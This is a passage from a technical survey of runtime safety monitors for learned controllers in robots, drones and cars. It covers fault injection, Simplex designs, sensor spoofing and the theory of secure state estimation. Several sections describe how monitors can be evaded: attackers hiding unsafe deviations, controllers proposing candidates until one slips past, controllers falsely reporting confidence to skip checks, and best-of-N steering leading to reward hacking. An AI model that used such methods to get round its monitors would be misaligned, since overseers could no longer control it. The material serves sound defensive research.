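Random bit errors also do much less damage than deliberate ones. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) cites attacks that ruined image classifiers with 11 to 17 chosen bit flips, while hundreds of random flips had little effect.

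### Planners and controllers in the CREATE study

Xie and colleagues compared two kinds of network in an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. A language model with almost 8 billion parameters plans subtasks such as collecting wood, and a controller with 61 million parameters chooses each movement. They flipped random bits in the results of both networks' calculations, errors that occur when designers lower a chip's voltage to save battery power. They ran each test at least 100 times.

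The planner's success rate collapsed at about 2 errors per 100 million bits. The controller kept working until about 1 error per 10,000 bits, 5,000 times as high. One reason is that the agent follows a plan for many steps, so one bad plan can misdirect hundreds of movements, while the controller can correct a bad movement at the next step.

The other reason is that large language models, such as the planner, contain a few values much larger than the rest, and their layers repeatedly rescale all values using the average and the spread. One large error can therefore distort every value in a layer. In one example, an error moved the average from 5.36 to 9.93. The controller's values are more even, and in a similar example their spread changed only from 7.05 to 7.21.

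Correct results almost never leave a known range, so Xie and colleagues added a small circuit that sets any result outside that range to zero. At 1 error per 100,000 bits, this raised the planner's success rate from 0 to 85% on one task and from 0 to 83% on another. The circuit takes up 0.08% of the chip's area. They also transformed the planner's weights in advance to spread the large values out evenly. This does not change the network's correct output, but it allows a narrower range. With both measures, the planner succeeded in about 86% of attempts on one task at 1 error per 100 bits.

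The errors were simulated, and failures on Minecraft tasks don't measure collision risk. For a robot, the most useful finding is that the planner needs more protection than the controller, especially since a speed-and-distance monitor can miss a bad plan.

### Error-correcting memory, limits and repetition

Error-correcting memory stores check bits along with the data. Each check bit records whether a group of data bits contains an even or odd number of ones. When a bit flips, the combination of check bits that no longer match the data shows which bit it was, and the memory flips it back. The usual version adds 8 check bits to every 64 data bits, and can correct one flipped bit in each set of 72 or detect two. Jha's and Xie's teams both assume that memory is protected this way. This protection doesn't correct calculation errors, such as when a processor reads the right numbers but multiplies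 them wrongly.

Limits can protect weights as well as results. *FRL-FI* (2022) describes a drone whose software records the smallest and largest weight in each layer, adds a 10% margin, and skips any calculation with a weight outside that range. The check added less than 2.7% to the running time, but it would miss a corrupted weight that stays within the range, such as one that changes from 0.1 to −0.1.

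Repeating a calculation catches smaller errors, and a checksum can show which part to repeat. A layer multiplies its inputs $x_j$ by weights $W_{ij}$ to produce outputs $y_i$, so the outputs must satisfy

$$\sum_i y_i = \sum_j \Big(\sum_i W_{ij}\Big)\, x_j$$

Designers can calculate the sums in brackets in advance. In the rover's network, the largest layer needs 10,000 multiplications, and the check adds only 100 more. If the two sides differ by more than rounding could cause, the computer repeats only that layer. The deadline has to leave time for the repeat, and Xie and colleagues warn that repeats can otherwise make a robot miss it. Repeating a layer helps only with temporary errors, because a damaged circuit will probably give the same wrong answer again.

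Detectors can also watch a drone's whole software chain for unusual values. *MAVFI* (2021) reports that a single flipped bit per flight lowered the success rate of simulated drones by 9.7% in an obstacle-dense environment. A simple statistical detector with a recovery step rescued up to 89.6% of the failed flights, and a neural-network detector rescued up to 100%.

### Identical copies and different methods

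The most thorough form of repetition is to run two copies of the network on separate hardware and compare their commands. If a fault affects one copy, the commands differ and the safe controller takes over. Xie and colleagues found that running two copies at least doubles the energy used for computing.

Comparing copies of a network detects hardware faults but not errors in what the network has learned, because copies with the same weights make the same mistakes. If the training data contained no overturned lorries and the network mistakes one for open sky, both copies will classify the road as clear. The delayed backup described earlier has the same weakness.

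Engineers combine different methods or sensors, such as satellite positioning and an acceleration sensor. The benefit depends on how often both fail for the same reason. Suppose each of two obstacle detectors misses one obstacle in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the same obstacle once in a million. If one miss in ten has a cause that affects both, such as fog, they miss it together about once in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Spotorno and colleagues list shared sensors, data preparation, hardware, training data and development tools as places to look for such causes.

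### Perception Simplex

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to self-driving cars. The researchers reviewed four fatal crashes with public investigation reports and found that in each, the software had missed or ignored something in the car's path. Their design keeps the learned object detector but adds a simple lidar program whose abilities engineers can calculate.

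The lidar sends out laser beams at fixed angles, one above the other. Starting with the lowest beam, the program draws a line from the point each beam hits to the point the next beam hits. This line is nearly level on a flat road and nearly vertical on the back of a car. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees from one line to the next, the program marks an obstacle. It doesn't identify the obstacle, because that isn't necessary for avoiding a collision.

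Since the beam angles are known, geometry shows which obstacles the program must find. Bansal and colleagues derive a bound of the form

$$h \ge k\,d + b$$

where $h$ is the obstacle's height, $d$ its distance, and $k$ and $b$ depend on the lidar and its position. The program detects every obstacle that satisfies this bound, provided that:

- the surface reflects enough laser light, which the matt black door from the earlier example would not;
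- the obstacle is wide enough for a beam to hit it, about 17 centimetres at a distance of 75 metres;
- at least one beam hits the road in front of it.

Haze cuts the lidar's range to roughly a tenth and fog to a hundredth. The proof covers the step that separates obstacles from the road, but not the later steps that outline obstacles and filter out false ones.

The two detectors run in parallel. Whenever either updates its list, the safety layer checks whether the learned detector has found every obstacle on the lidar program's list. If the learned detector has missed one, the safety layer calculates whether the car could hit that obstacle within the time needed to stop, and brakes if so. Otherwise the learned system drives.

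The guarantee applies to stationary obstacles and only up to a certain speed:

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{(aL)^2 + 2aD} - aL$$

Here $D$ is the available stopping distance, $a$ the braking deceleration and $L$ the computing delay. For an obstacle 75 centimetres high, and assuming a delay of 10 milliseconds, Bansal and colleagues obtain a speed limit of 17.71 metres per second, about 64 kilometres per hour. However, they measured worst-case times of 38 milliseconds for detection and 10 milliseconds for the checks that follow, which would lower the limit to about 17.4 metres per second.

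The researchers tested the lidar program on recordings from Waymo's cars. In 16 clear-weather scenes, 7,565 labelled obstacles posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 as detected, and the researchers examined the other 163 by hand. In 153 cases the label was larger than the object or in the wrong place, and in 10 the program had found the object but split it in two. They concluded that the program had missed none of the obstacles. The recordings contained no fog or rain, which would have made detection harder.

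In 2,400 simulations, a car approached a stationary vehicle at various speeds and distances. The learned detector failed to report the vehicle in one third of the runs. Below the speed limit, the outcomes were the same as in runs where the car braked fully from the start, so the only collisions were those that braking could not have prevented. Above the limit, the car crashed more often than it did with immediate full braking.

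The safety layer can only brake. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps onto the road. If the learned system fails to detect the deer, the safety layer brakes. Once the learned system detects it, the safety layer stops intervening, even if the car then hits the deer, because swerving might cause a worse crash and the safety layer cannot assess that risk.

### Synergistic Simplex

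The lidar program does not account for lanes, so the car may brake for a vehicle parked safely in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces this unnecessary braking by letting the two layers exchange information in both directions.

The learned layer sends lane positions to the safety layer. The car then brakes for an overlooked obstacle in its own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores those further away. The safety layer also sends the position of an overlooked obstacle to the learned planner and requests a new plan. If the new plan passes the safety check, the car follows it instead of stopping.

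Monitors in safety designs normally may not use learned information. Bansal and colleagues allow it if neither the lane detector nor the obstacle detector uses the other's output. The monitor still may not use information from any step that feeds the obstacle detector, because a single fault there could mislead both.

Under this condition, they prove that the car stays as safe as with Perception Simplex when only obstacle detection fails. When lane detection fails too, it is less safe. Let $f_1$ be the probability that a lane error alone leads to a dangerous action, $f_2$ the probability that an overlooked obstacle does, and $f_3$ the probability that the lane error also misleads the safety layer. With both detectors wrong, the probability of a dangerous action is

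$$f_1 \;\text{(Perception Simplex)}, \qquad f_1 + f_2 f_3 - f_1 f_2 f_3 \;\text{(Synergistic Simplex)}$$

With illustrative values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5, this is 10% for Perception Simplex, 32.5% for Synergistic Simplex and 55% for the learned system alone.

The rate at which both detectors fail together is therefore crucial. Bansal and colleagues assume the detectors fail independently, but in their test a single end-to-end network, TransFuser++, produced both outputs. An unusual image could make both outputs wrong at once, and the car might then ignore an obstacle for which Perception Simplex would have braked.

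The driving tests took place in a simulator, with ten runs for each combination of design and situation:

| Design | Overlooked obstacle in the car's lane | Overlooked obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | Collided in every run | Finished all 10 runs, in about 10.5 seconds |
| Perception Simplex | Stopped safely in every run | Finished 1 of 10 runs, in 15.3 seconds |
| Synergistic Simplex, with lane information | Stopped safely in every run | Finished 7 of 10 runs, in about 15.1 seconds |

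Lane information prevented most of the unnecessary stops without causing a collision. Ten runs are too few to give a reliable rate, and the tests assumed stationary obstacles, working sensors and correct lane detection. TransFuser++ cannot accept new constraints, so the researchers tested replanning separately with another planner. The car got past the obstacle in its lane in 29 of 39 runs. No test has combined both directions in one vehicle.

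### Machines that may stop and machines that must keep operating

A rover or delivery robot can respond to almost any malfunction by stopping. Engineers call such a machine fail-safe. An aircraft has to be fail-operational, meaning it must keep working after a fault until it lands. A car is in between, since it can brake at any time but may not be safe stopped in a motorway lane.

When a braking controller takes over, it can send the same command whatever the learned controller was doing, but a flight controller needs the aircraft's current speed, height and attitude, so it has to run continuously in the background and receive its own measurements. Its recoverable set is also more restrictive, because it may contain only states from which the aircraft can still reach a landing place with the remaining fuel or battery charge.

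The safe controller also has to keep working for longer. If its hardware fails on average once in 100,000 hours, the chance of a failure is about 1 in 360 million during one second of braking and about 1 in 100,000 during an hour's flight to an airport.

Two copies of the safe controller are enough for a machine that may stop, because any disagreement between them can trigger the brakes. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so it needs a third copy or another way to identify the faulty one. The sensors, power supplies and actuators that the safe controller uses need the same redundancy.

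Small drones can hardly carry so much equipment. *FRL-FI* estimates that, compared with using the limits on weights described above, tripling the computing hardware would shorten the safe flight distance of one simulated drone by 9.3% and that of the much smaller DJI Spark by 87.8%. For such a small drone, a simple fallback that lands immediately may be safer than one that tries to finish the flight, if there is a suitable place to land below.

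Feng and colleagues propose measuring recovery by injecting faults and recording how often the fallback succeeds and how long it takes. On a rover, such a test can end when the wheels stop, but on an aircraft it has to continue until landing.

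## What happens when the safety monitor is fed false measurements?

Isolating the safe domain does not help if its sensor is wrong. Suppose the robot from the braking calculation is driving at 3 metres per second towards a wall 1 metre away, but its lidar reports 5 metres. Because 5 metres is more than the 2.1 metres the robot needs to stop, the monitor passes on the learned controller's command and the robot hits the wall.

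Both domains on Nesti and colleagues' rover rely on the same lidar, so one false reading gives both the wrong distance. Spotorno and colleagues warn that a Simplex design does not by itself make the two sides independent. A separate sensor for the monitor helps against malware in the rich domain, and independent obstacle detection helps against non-malicious errors. An attacker outside the system can still cause false readings in the monitor's own sensor. Bulusu describes an attack in which a single tone made a drone's gyroscope resonate. The false rotation rates passed through the state estimate into the attitude controller and destabilised the drone.

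### Forged readings and created conditions

An attacker can forge a reading, for example by firing laser pulses that make a clear corridor look blocked to the rover's lidar. An attacker can also create a real obstacle, for example by pushing a trolley into the rover's path, which the lidar then reports correctly. A digital signature on the lidar's message would be valid in both cases, because the lidar did send it.

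Al-Eryani makes this distinction for mobile radio networks, where a controller balances the load between radio cells partly on the basis of reports from phones. An attacker with enough phones can overload a cell with real traffic. The phones' reports will be true, so the monitor still receives the actual state and can switch in time. In a simulation, the fallback kept the network safe when the attacker added up to 2 sessions per period to one cell, but not 5. With 5, the monitor switched correctly, but the fallback couldn't handle the load. A box thrown in front of the rover can cause the same problem.

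Forged readings are harder to deal with, because the monitor may have no reason to switch.

### Two sensors or three

Suppose two sensors measure the distance to the same wall, and at most one of them is corrupt. If one reads 1 metre and the other 5, the monitor can detect that something is wrong but cannot determine which distance is correct. Waiting for more readings does not help if the attacker makes the false ones change consistently with the robot's movement.

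If at most one sensor is corrupt, adding a third lets the monitor determine the true distance. If the readings are 1, 1 and 5 metres, the wall must be 1 metre away, because a distance of 5 metres would require two corrupt sensors. In general, the monitor needs $2q + 1$ sensors measuring the same distance to cope with $q$ corrupt ones. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) gives the corresponding limit for machines with many kinds of sensor, whose state nobody can reliably reconstruct if an attacker controls at least half of the sensors.

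### Sparse observability

When sensors measure different things, what they measure matters as well as how many there are. A distance sensor can replace a speed sensor, because successive distances give the speed, but a speed sensor cannot replace a distance sensor, because the robot could be moving at the same speed anywhere in the corridor. Engineers call a system observable if a series of measurements determines its state.

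A system is $k$-sparse observable if it remains observable no matter which $k$ sensors are removed. According to *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015), a computer can recover the exact state from noiseless measurements with up to $q$ corrupt sensors if and only if the system is $2q$-sparse observable. The number doubles because the computer has to rule out every wrong state. The correct state may conflict with the readings of up to $q$ sensors, and a wrong state may conflict with those of up to $q$ others. Both states fit the readings of all the remaining sensors, so those readings have to be enough to determine the state.

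The formal definition uses a linear model of the system:

$$x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k, \qquad y_k = C x_k + a_k$$

The matrix $A$ describes how the state changes by itself, $B$ the effect of the commands and $C$ what each sensor measures. The attacker adds $a_k$, which can be any size but is non-zero on at most $q$ sensors. Let $\Gamma$ be a set of $2q$ sensors and $C_{\Gamma^c}$ the matrix $C$ without their rows. The system is $2q$-sparse observable if, for every choice of $\Gamma$,

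$$\operatorname{rank} \begin{pmatrix} C_{\Gamma^c} \\ C_{\Gamma^c} A \\ \vdots \\ C_{\Gamma^c} A^{n-1} \end{pmatrix} = n$$

where $n$ is the number of state variables. With three distance sensors and a single unknown distance, removing any two leaves one sensor and a rank of 1, so the system tolerates one corrupt sensor. With two sensors, nothing is left.

### Al-Eryani's theorem

Proofs for Simplex designs usually assume that the monitor knows the true state, or that its errors are random. Al-Eryani's 2026 study asks what the monitor needs when an attacker chooses the errors. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

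- The system follows a known linear model, the measurements contain no noise, and the switch to the fallback takes no time.
- The attacker controls a fixed set of at most $q$ measurement channels and also influences the learned controller.
- The monitor may interrupt the learned controller only after the state has left a trigger set, a region inside the recoverable set.
- The learned controller is able to steer the system in the direction that the attacker wants to hide.

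Under these assumptions, the monitor can guarantee safety if and only if the system is $2q$-sparse observable. If the condition holds, the monitor can calculate the true state, and the ordinary Simplex argument applies.

The proof of the other half constructs an attack. If the condition fails, there is some deviation $z$ that shows up on no more than $2q$ channels, now or later. The attacker takes control of half of these channels. The learned controller then steers the system away from a harmless trajectory, so that the true state is

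$$x_k = x_k^{\text{harmless}} + \alpha A^k z$$

with $\alpha$ large enough to make the state unsafe. On the channels under their control, the attacker subtracts the effect of the deviation, so these channels show the harmless trajectory. The other half show the dangerous one, and all remaining channels look the same either way.

The readings could now mean either that the system is in danger and the attacker controls the first half of the channels, or that the system is safe and the attacker controls the other half. Both explanations require at most $q$ compromised channels and predict exactly the same readings, so better software or a faster computer cannot tell them apart. If the monitor does not intervene on the harmless trajectory, it will not intervene on the dangerous one either.

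This attack requires precise knowledge of the system. When the attacker's model was wrong by 1%, the false readings revealed the attack in 92% of simulated cases. When it was wrong by 0.5%, they revealed it in 76%. The learned controller may also be unable to steer in the hidden direction. In a simulated network of six cells, it could not do so with only one or two actuators. A system that fails the condition may therefore still be hard to attack, but its monitor no longer provides a guarantee.

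### Which side of the boundary?

A monitor does not need to know the whole state. The rover's monitor has to know the gap to the nearest wall, but not how far along the corridor the rover has come. Al-Eryani therefore proves a second version of the theorem with a weaker condition. If $Hx$ is the quantity that decides whether a state is safe, then for every set $\Gamma$ of $2q$ channels

$$\mathcal{N}(A, C_{\Gamma^c}) \subseteq \ker H$$

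The left side contains all deviations that the remaining channels cannot detect, and the right side contains all deviations that do not affect safety. The condition allows an attacker to hide a deviation as long as it does not affect safety.

*Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a vehicle on a flat surface with two sensors for each of its two position coordinates and each of its two velocities. An attacker who corrupts one position sensor can make the position ambiguous, as in the example with two distance sensors. The velocity remains certain, because the vehicle can also calculate it from successive positions. Engineers can therefore guarantee a speed limit in advance against any attack on one sensor, but they cannot do the same for a limit on position.

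Al-Eryani's figures come from a simulated radio network and not from a moving machine. Six cells form a ring, and excess load in one cell spills over to its neighbours. The monitor reads eight channels, six based on phone reports and two from counters inside base stations. The number of corrupt channels it can tolerate depends on the safety condition:

| Safety condition | Corrupt channels tolerated |
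|---|---|
| No cell may be overloaded | 1 |
| Three particular cells, adjacent or alternating, may not be overloaded | 1 |
| One particular cell, or two on opposite sides of the ring, may not be overloaded | 2 |
| The total load must stay within a limit | 3 |

The total does best because deviations that stay hidden in this ring can cancel out across cells. For example, the load may rise in two neighbouring cells and fall by the same amount in the two cells opposite. A monitor that checks only the total can ignore this pattern because the total does not change. Individual cells may still be overloaded, so this helps only if the total is what matters to the operator.

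Across 32 simulated networks, a condition on total load raised the number of corrupt channels that could be tolerated in 78% of cases. It made no difference in networks whose cells formed a one-way chain.

These whole numbers can be misleading when engineers estimate the model from data. With a 0.14% error in the matrix $A$, the calculated number of corrupt channels the ring could tolerate was three instead of one. The error made hidden deviations look visible, although measurement noise would obscure them in practice. Al-Eryani therefore recommends setting a minimum for the margin, which measures how clearly the remaining channels show a deviation.

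### Placing trusted sensors

The theorem lets the attacker choose which channels to corrupt, but engineers often know that the attacker cannot reach some of them. Someone with a bag of phones can influence phone reports but cannot rewrite a counter inside a base station. With three such counters, Al-Eryani's ring tolerates two corrupt channels if the attacker might control any channel. If the counters are safe from attack, it tolerates the corruption of all six phone-based channels, because the three counters determine the state by themselves and the monitor could ignore the phones.

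With only two counters, protecting them made no difference in the original set-up because of where they were placed. The ring still tolerated just one corrupt channel. In the hidden pattern described above, the two cells between the rising and the falling pair keep their normal load, so counters there record nothing unusual. Al-Eryani's placement calculation shows that two counters are enough if they are in neighbouring cells. Spreading sensors as widely as possible can therefore be the wrong choice, although another network may need a different arrangement.

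The same calculation could guide sensor placement on a robot. A wheel encoder, which counts the turns of a wheel, sits inside the machine, and its readings are hard to falsify from a distance. But it cannot measure the gap to a wall, so the rover would also need a trustworthy distance sensor.

### Forcing the fallback

A cautious monitor makes a different attack possible. Suppose the rover has two distance sensors and always uses the shorter reading. An attacker who controls one of them can report a false obstacle 20 centimetres away and keep the rover stopped all day. A third sensor would prevent this, but someone could still stop the rover by putting a trolley in front of it. Anyone who can push the machine's real or apparent state to the switching boundary can force the fallback to take over.

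Al-Eryani compared five monitors under the same attack on the six-cell ring. The attack corrupted two channels, one more than the ring tolerates. A cell is overloaded when its deviation reaches 1.

| Monitor's rule | Fallback takes over | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Believe the explanation that suits the attacker | Never | 52.9 |
| Fit one state to all readings and suspect none of them | At step 14 | 0.770 |
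| Switch as soon as the explanations disagree | At step 5 | 0.228 |
| Switch when any plausible state reaches the boundary | At step 13 | 0.580 |
| The same, but using plausible states from a few steps ago | At step 18, too late | 18.5 |

The monitor that switched to the fallback at the first disagreement kept the network safe but interrupted the learned controller long before there was any danger. The set-valued monitor, which considers every plausible state, switched eight steps later and also kept the network safe. It cannot miss a danger as long as the true state is among the plausible ones. Al-Eryani considers the set-valued monitor the best compromise, but the attacker still decides when the fallback takes over.

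Noise makes needless interruptions more likely. If the noise over the monitor's observation window is at most $\bar v$, the plausible values of the safety quantity can differ by up to

$$D = \frac{2\bar v}{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the margin after the removal of any $2q$ channels. Suppose the learned controller should be free to operate up to a deviation of 0.2 and the monitor switches at 0.3. The spread $D$ then has to be at most 0.1. With the ring's margin of 0.913 in this test, the monitor can tolerate noise of up to about 0.046. With a margin of zero, the spread has no limit, and the fallback may stay in charge permanently.

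Some attackers can force a fallback without forging anything. *Human Driver Temperament and the Safety Impact of a C-V2X Denial-of-Service Flooding* (2026) simulates automated cars that receive traffic-light data by radio. Each second, a transmitter parked at the junction sends 1,000 junk messages, but each car can process only 600 messages. A car treats its traffic-light data as out of date after half a second without a valid message. One second later it either makes a controlled stop or continues in a simpler driving mode, depending on its design.

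A needless stop can cause harm too. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) cites incidents in which automated vehicles stopped as a precaution and then blocked traffic and got in the way of emergency services. A drone that lands whenever it suspects an attack may come down in a dangerous place or in the attacker's hands. For a slow delivery robot on a wide pavement, a needless stop usually does much less harm than a missed obstacle, so a rule of stopping when in doubt is easier to justify.

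### A drone that allows for every plausible position

In *Secure Safety Filter* (2025), Tan, Sundar and colleagues tested a set-valued design on a real quadcopter. The drone had to fly around a square with corners 2.8 metres from the centre in each direction, without crossing a boundary at 3 metres. The filter received two copies of the drone's position and velocity. In each test, the researchers falsified the position along one axis in one copy.

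The filter is designed for the case where any single measurement may be false. Every 50 milliseconds, it leaves out each measurement in turn and checks whether the others fit a possible movement of the drone. This produces a list of plausible positions. The filter then looks for the command closest to the original that satisfies the control barrier condition for every position on the list. If there is no such command, it orders the drone to stop in the air.

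| False position reading | With an ordinary safety filter |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2.5 metres | The drone crossed the boundary |
| Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.75 metres | It stayed inside |
| A quarter of the true value | It crossed the boundary |
| The true value plus 1.5 metres | It crossed the boundary |

The researchers switched on the new filter during each attack. In all four cases, the drone returned to the permitted area if it had left it and continued its route safely.

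The protection somewhat restricted the drone's movement. When the false reading was 1.5 metres too high, the filter could not rule out that a drone at 1.5 metres was actually at 3 metres, on the boundary. It therefore had to hold the drone back on that side, and Tan and colleagues report that the drone flew more cautiously there.

The test was easier for the filter to handle than a real attack would be. Both copies came from the same flight controller, so they matched exactly until the researchers altered one in software. Two separate sets of sensors would always differ slightly, and a fake satellite signal could falsify both sets of readings at once. The safety proof also assumes that an acceptable command always exists, which is hard to establish in advance.

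Computing time can become a problem on larger machines. One suspect among eight measurements gives eight combinations to check, but ten among thirty give about 30 million. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) proposes a bound that takes much less work to compute.

### Physical consistency checks

Many defences, like the residual described earlier, compare sensor readings with each other or with the laws of motion. These checks catch careless forgeries, but an attacker may be able to change several readings so that they remain consistent.

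Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, demonstrate this with a simulated group of drones. The drones compare their satellite positions with the distances they measure between each other by radio. If an attacker shifts every drone's satellite position by the same amount $c$, the differences stay the same:

$$(z_i + c) - (z_j + c) = z_i - z_j$$

The whole group drifts off course while the distances between the drones all remain correct. One published detector raised an alarm only 1.7% of the time, less than its false-alarm rate of 5%. A separate monitor that compared each drone's satellite position with its motion sensors detected the attack in all 20 runs at each speed tested, but it could not provide the drones' true positions.

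To correct false satellite positions, some of the drones need an anchor, which is a position estimate that does not depend on satellites, such as one from a camera that recognises landmarks. With anchors on part of the group, Park and Yoo recovered the other drones' positions with a median error of 39 centimetres, even though the satellite positions were off by about 10 metres. If an anchor's own estimate drifts by 1 centimetre per second, the rule they measured implies that an attacker can shift the group undetected by nearly 4 centimetres per second, or more than 2 metres a minute. Errors common to several anchors are worse. When 10% of the anchors failed together, the detection rate fell from 100% to 17%.

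In real flight, vibration, temperature changes and electromagnetic interference can hide an attack or look like one, as *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) points out. A detector with a low threshold will often interrupt harmless flights, while one with a high threshold lets an attacker do more without being detected.

### Recovery after a sensor attack

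Some designs try to keep the machine working during an attack instead of shutting it down. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, 2022) presents one such system, DeLorean. When an existing detector raises an alarm, DeLorean uses the growth of errors over the last few steps to work out which sensors are under attack. It replaces their readings with estimates based on stored data from before the attack and continues to use the other sensors.

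An earlier method ignored all sensor readings after an alarm. With this method, a drone that was supposed to climb to 10 metres rose to 18 because it no longer had any measurement of its height. In a similar test, DeLorean kept the drone within 1.5 metres of its intended path.

Dash and colleagues also tested DeLorean on three real drones and a rover. The vehicles completed every mission with up to three of their five types of sensor under attack, and 80% of missions with all five under attack. On average, they completed 92.5% of missions, and none crashed. The researchers simulated the attacks in software. They assumed there were no obstacles on the route and that the attacker could not act before the vehicle had recorded some reliable data.

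In simulated flights with a modest wind and no attack, three existing detectors raised false alarms in 15 to 20% of missions. DeLorean's diagnosis classified most of these alarms as harmless and started a needless recovery in only 5% of missions.

Recovery can begin only after an attack is detected, which may take too long. When an attacker gradually altered the satellite position readings, detection took up to 15 to 18 seconds. DeLorean stores enough data to reconstruct the vehicle's position afterwards, but the vehicle steers by false readings until the alarm. A rover moving at 1 metre per second could travel 15 metres in 15 seconds. Such a system can save a mission, but the machine still needs a monitor that keeps it safe before the attack is detected.

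*SpecGuard* (2024) adds safety rules to the recovery, such as staying inside a permitted area and keeping a distance from obstacles. Without protection, every simulated attack caused a violation of at least one rule. With the version that takes over after an alarm, only 13.5% of obvious attacks and 14.8% of gradual ones did. That version also prevented all collisions and boundary violations under the obvious attacks. However, SpecGuard's recovery controller is itself a neural network trained by trial and error, so a Simplex design would have to treat it as another learned controller and check its commands.

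## What does the separation guarantee, and what does it leave open?

The strongest claim for the separation is that a machine's safety does not depend on what its learned controller does. If the claim holds, engineers can retrain the neural network, replace it or even lose it to an intruder without changing the safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this claim and sets out the premises it needs.

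### From the premises to the claim

In their model, the safety monitor draws up a certified set in each period, which contains every command it is willing to pass on. A command counts as safe if it keeps the machine in the safe set and leaves it in a state from which the fallback can still recover. The argument has three premises:

1. The learned controller can reach the motors only by choosing a command from the certified set. If it chooses anything else, the fallback takes over.
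2. The certified set contains no unsafe command.
3. The fallback keeps the machine safe from every state that certified commands can lead to.

If the machine starts in a recoverable state, the claim can be proved one period at a time, as in the earlier Simplex argument. In each period, either the command is in the certified set and the machine stays recoverable, or the fallback takes over in time.

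Like that argument, the proof covers malware as well as a badly trained network. It holds even if the controller has access to the machine's true state and every sensor error, or if someone replaces the controller mid-run. Ordinary Simplex is the special case where the monitor has the exact state and evaluates one command per period.

The guarantee requires the second premise to hold in every period. If the certified set contains an unsafe command in 1% of periods, a controller that can find that command will execute it in 1% of periods. Wan and colleagues add that an unsafe command in this sense does not always cause an accident. A machine that violates the premise may therefore avoid accidents, but there is no guarantee that it will.

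### The terms of the risk bound

In practice, each premise holds only with a certain probability. Wan and colleagues therefore put an upper limit on the probability that the machine leaves the safe set at least once during a run of $T$ periods:

$$P(\text{violation}) \le \Gamma + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t + \eta$$

- $\Gamma$ is the probability that the machine's true state is, at any time during the run, outside the range of states that the monitor considers possible.
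- $\varepsilon_t$ is the probability that the monitor's calculation in period $t$ goes wrong and admits a command that is unsafe in one of those possible states.
- $\eta$ is the probability that the safety argument from the design stage fails in operation, for example because the fallback does not work as the engineers proved it would.

The sum in the middle can grow quickly. Nesti and colleagues' rover makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so an error probability of one in a million per decision adds up to 3.6% an hour. Wan and colleagues recommend a fixed calculation that uses no random sampling and admits only commands that are safe in every possible state. If engineers have shown that this calculation is correct, every $\varepsilon_t$ is zero and the limit is $\Gamma + \eta$.

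$\Gamma$ is easy to underestimate. Suppose the monitor estimates 13 quantities and gives each a range that contains the true value 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all 13 ranges are right at once only 51% of the time. To raise that to 95%, each range must be about one and a half times as wide. That 95% still applies only to a single moment, while $\Gamma$ covers the whole run.

The learned controller does not appear in the formula, so a poor network triggers the fallback more often and gets less work done, but the limit on the risk stays the same. However, Wan and colleagues prove the formula without calculating it for a real machine, and $\eta$ is probably the hardest term to estimate because it includes whatever the design model left out. Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot shows that such omissions can matter, since it kept to its limit in simulation but not on a real floor.

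The formula also does not cover cases in which another program delays the monitor past its deadline or an intruder uses a hypervisor flaw to reach the motors directly. If the learned controller can bypass the monitor with probability $p$, the risk is at least $p$ times the share of its commands that would be harmful. An intruder can choose to send only harmful commands, which raises this lower bound to $p$.

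### Repeated proposals

Robots that plan with large models often generate several candidate commands and try another when the monitor rejects one. This causes a problem if the monitor tests each candidate separately. Suppose the test wrongly admits an unsafe command 5% of the time, every candidate happens to be unsafe, and the errors are independent. The probability that at least one of $n$ candidates passes is

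$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^n$$

This is 5% for one candidate, 40% for 10 and 92% for 50. The learned controller only has to keep proposing candidates, as many planners do by design, and does not need to be malicious.

If a test has a 5% chance of wrongly admitting each candidate, the chance that it wrongly admits at least one depends on how its errors are related. The risk is highest, and higher than with independent errors, when the test is never wrong about two candidates at once. The probabilities then add up, so 20 candidates are enough to make a wrong admission certain. If the test is instead wrong about either all candidates or none, the risk stays at 5% however many are tried. Engineers rarely know which case applies, so the error rate per candidate tells them little about the risk per decision.

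Certifying the whole set at once solves this problem. The robot in the earlier braking calculation can stop within 0.9 metres from any speed up to 1.8 metres per second. Its monitor estimates that the wall is between 0.9 and 1.3 metres away, using a method whose range contains the true distance 95% of the time, so it allows speeds up to 1.8 metres per second. If the learned controller proposes 50 different speeds, the monitor will reject every one above that limit. An unsafe speed can pass only if the wall is closer than 0.9 metres, which would be a single error in the distance estimate and is no more likely after 50 proposals than after one.

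The monitor must also calculate the certified set of commands without relying on what the learned controller reports about itself. Wan and colleagues give the example of a monitor that skips the check when the controller reports high confidence. A faulty or infected controller could report full confidence every time and so bypass the check. Letting the controller remove commands from the certified set is harmless, because the remaining commands are still safe.

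Controllers in current research commonly test candidate actions one by one. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026) describes a controller that estimates the risk of each candidate with a trained model, keeps those below a threshold and picks the one with the highest expected value. The threshold limits only the estimated risk, so an action whose true risk is above the threshold can still be chosen if the model underestimates it.

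Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with a simulated robot arm in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*. A vision-language-action model proposed up to 75 short movements at a time, and a checking program simulated each one to predict its result. The researchers gave the checker an error of about 10 centimetres in the positions of objects. The checker discarded every movement it predicted to be unsafe and chose the most promising of the rest. Over the same set of decisions, the chosen movement still broke a safety rule 95 times when there were five candidates and 161 times when there were 75.

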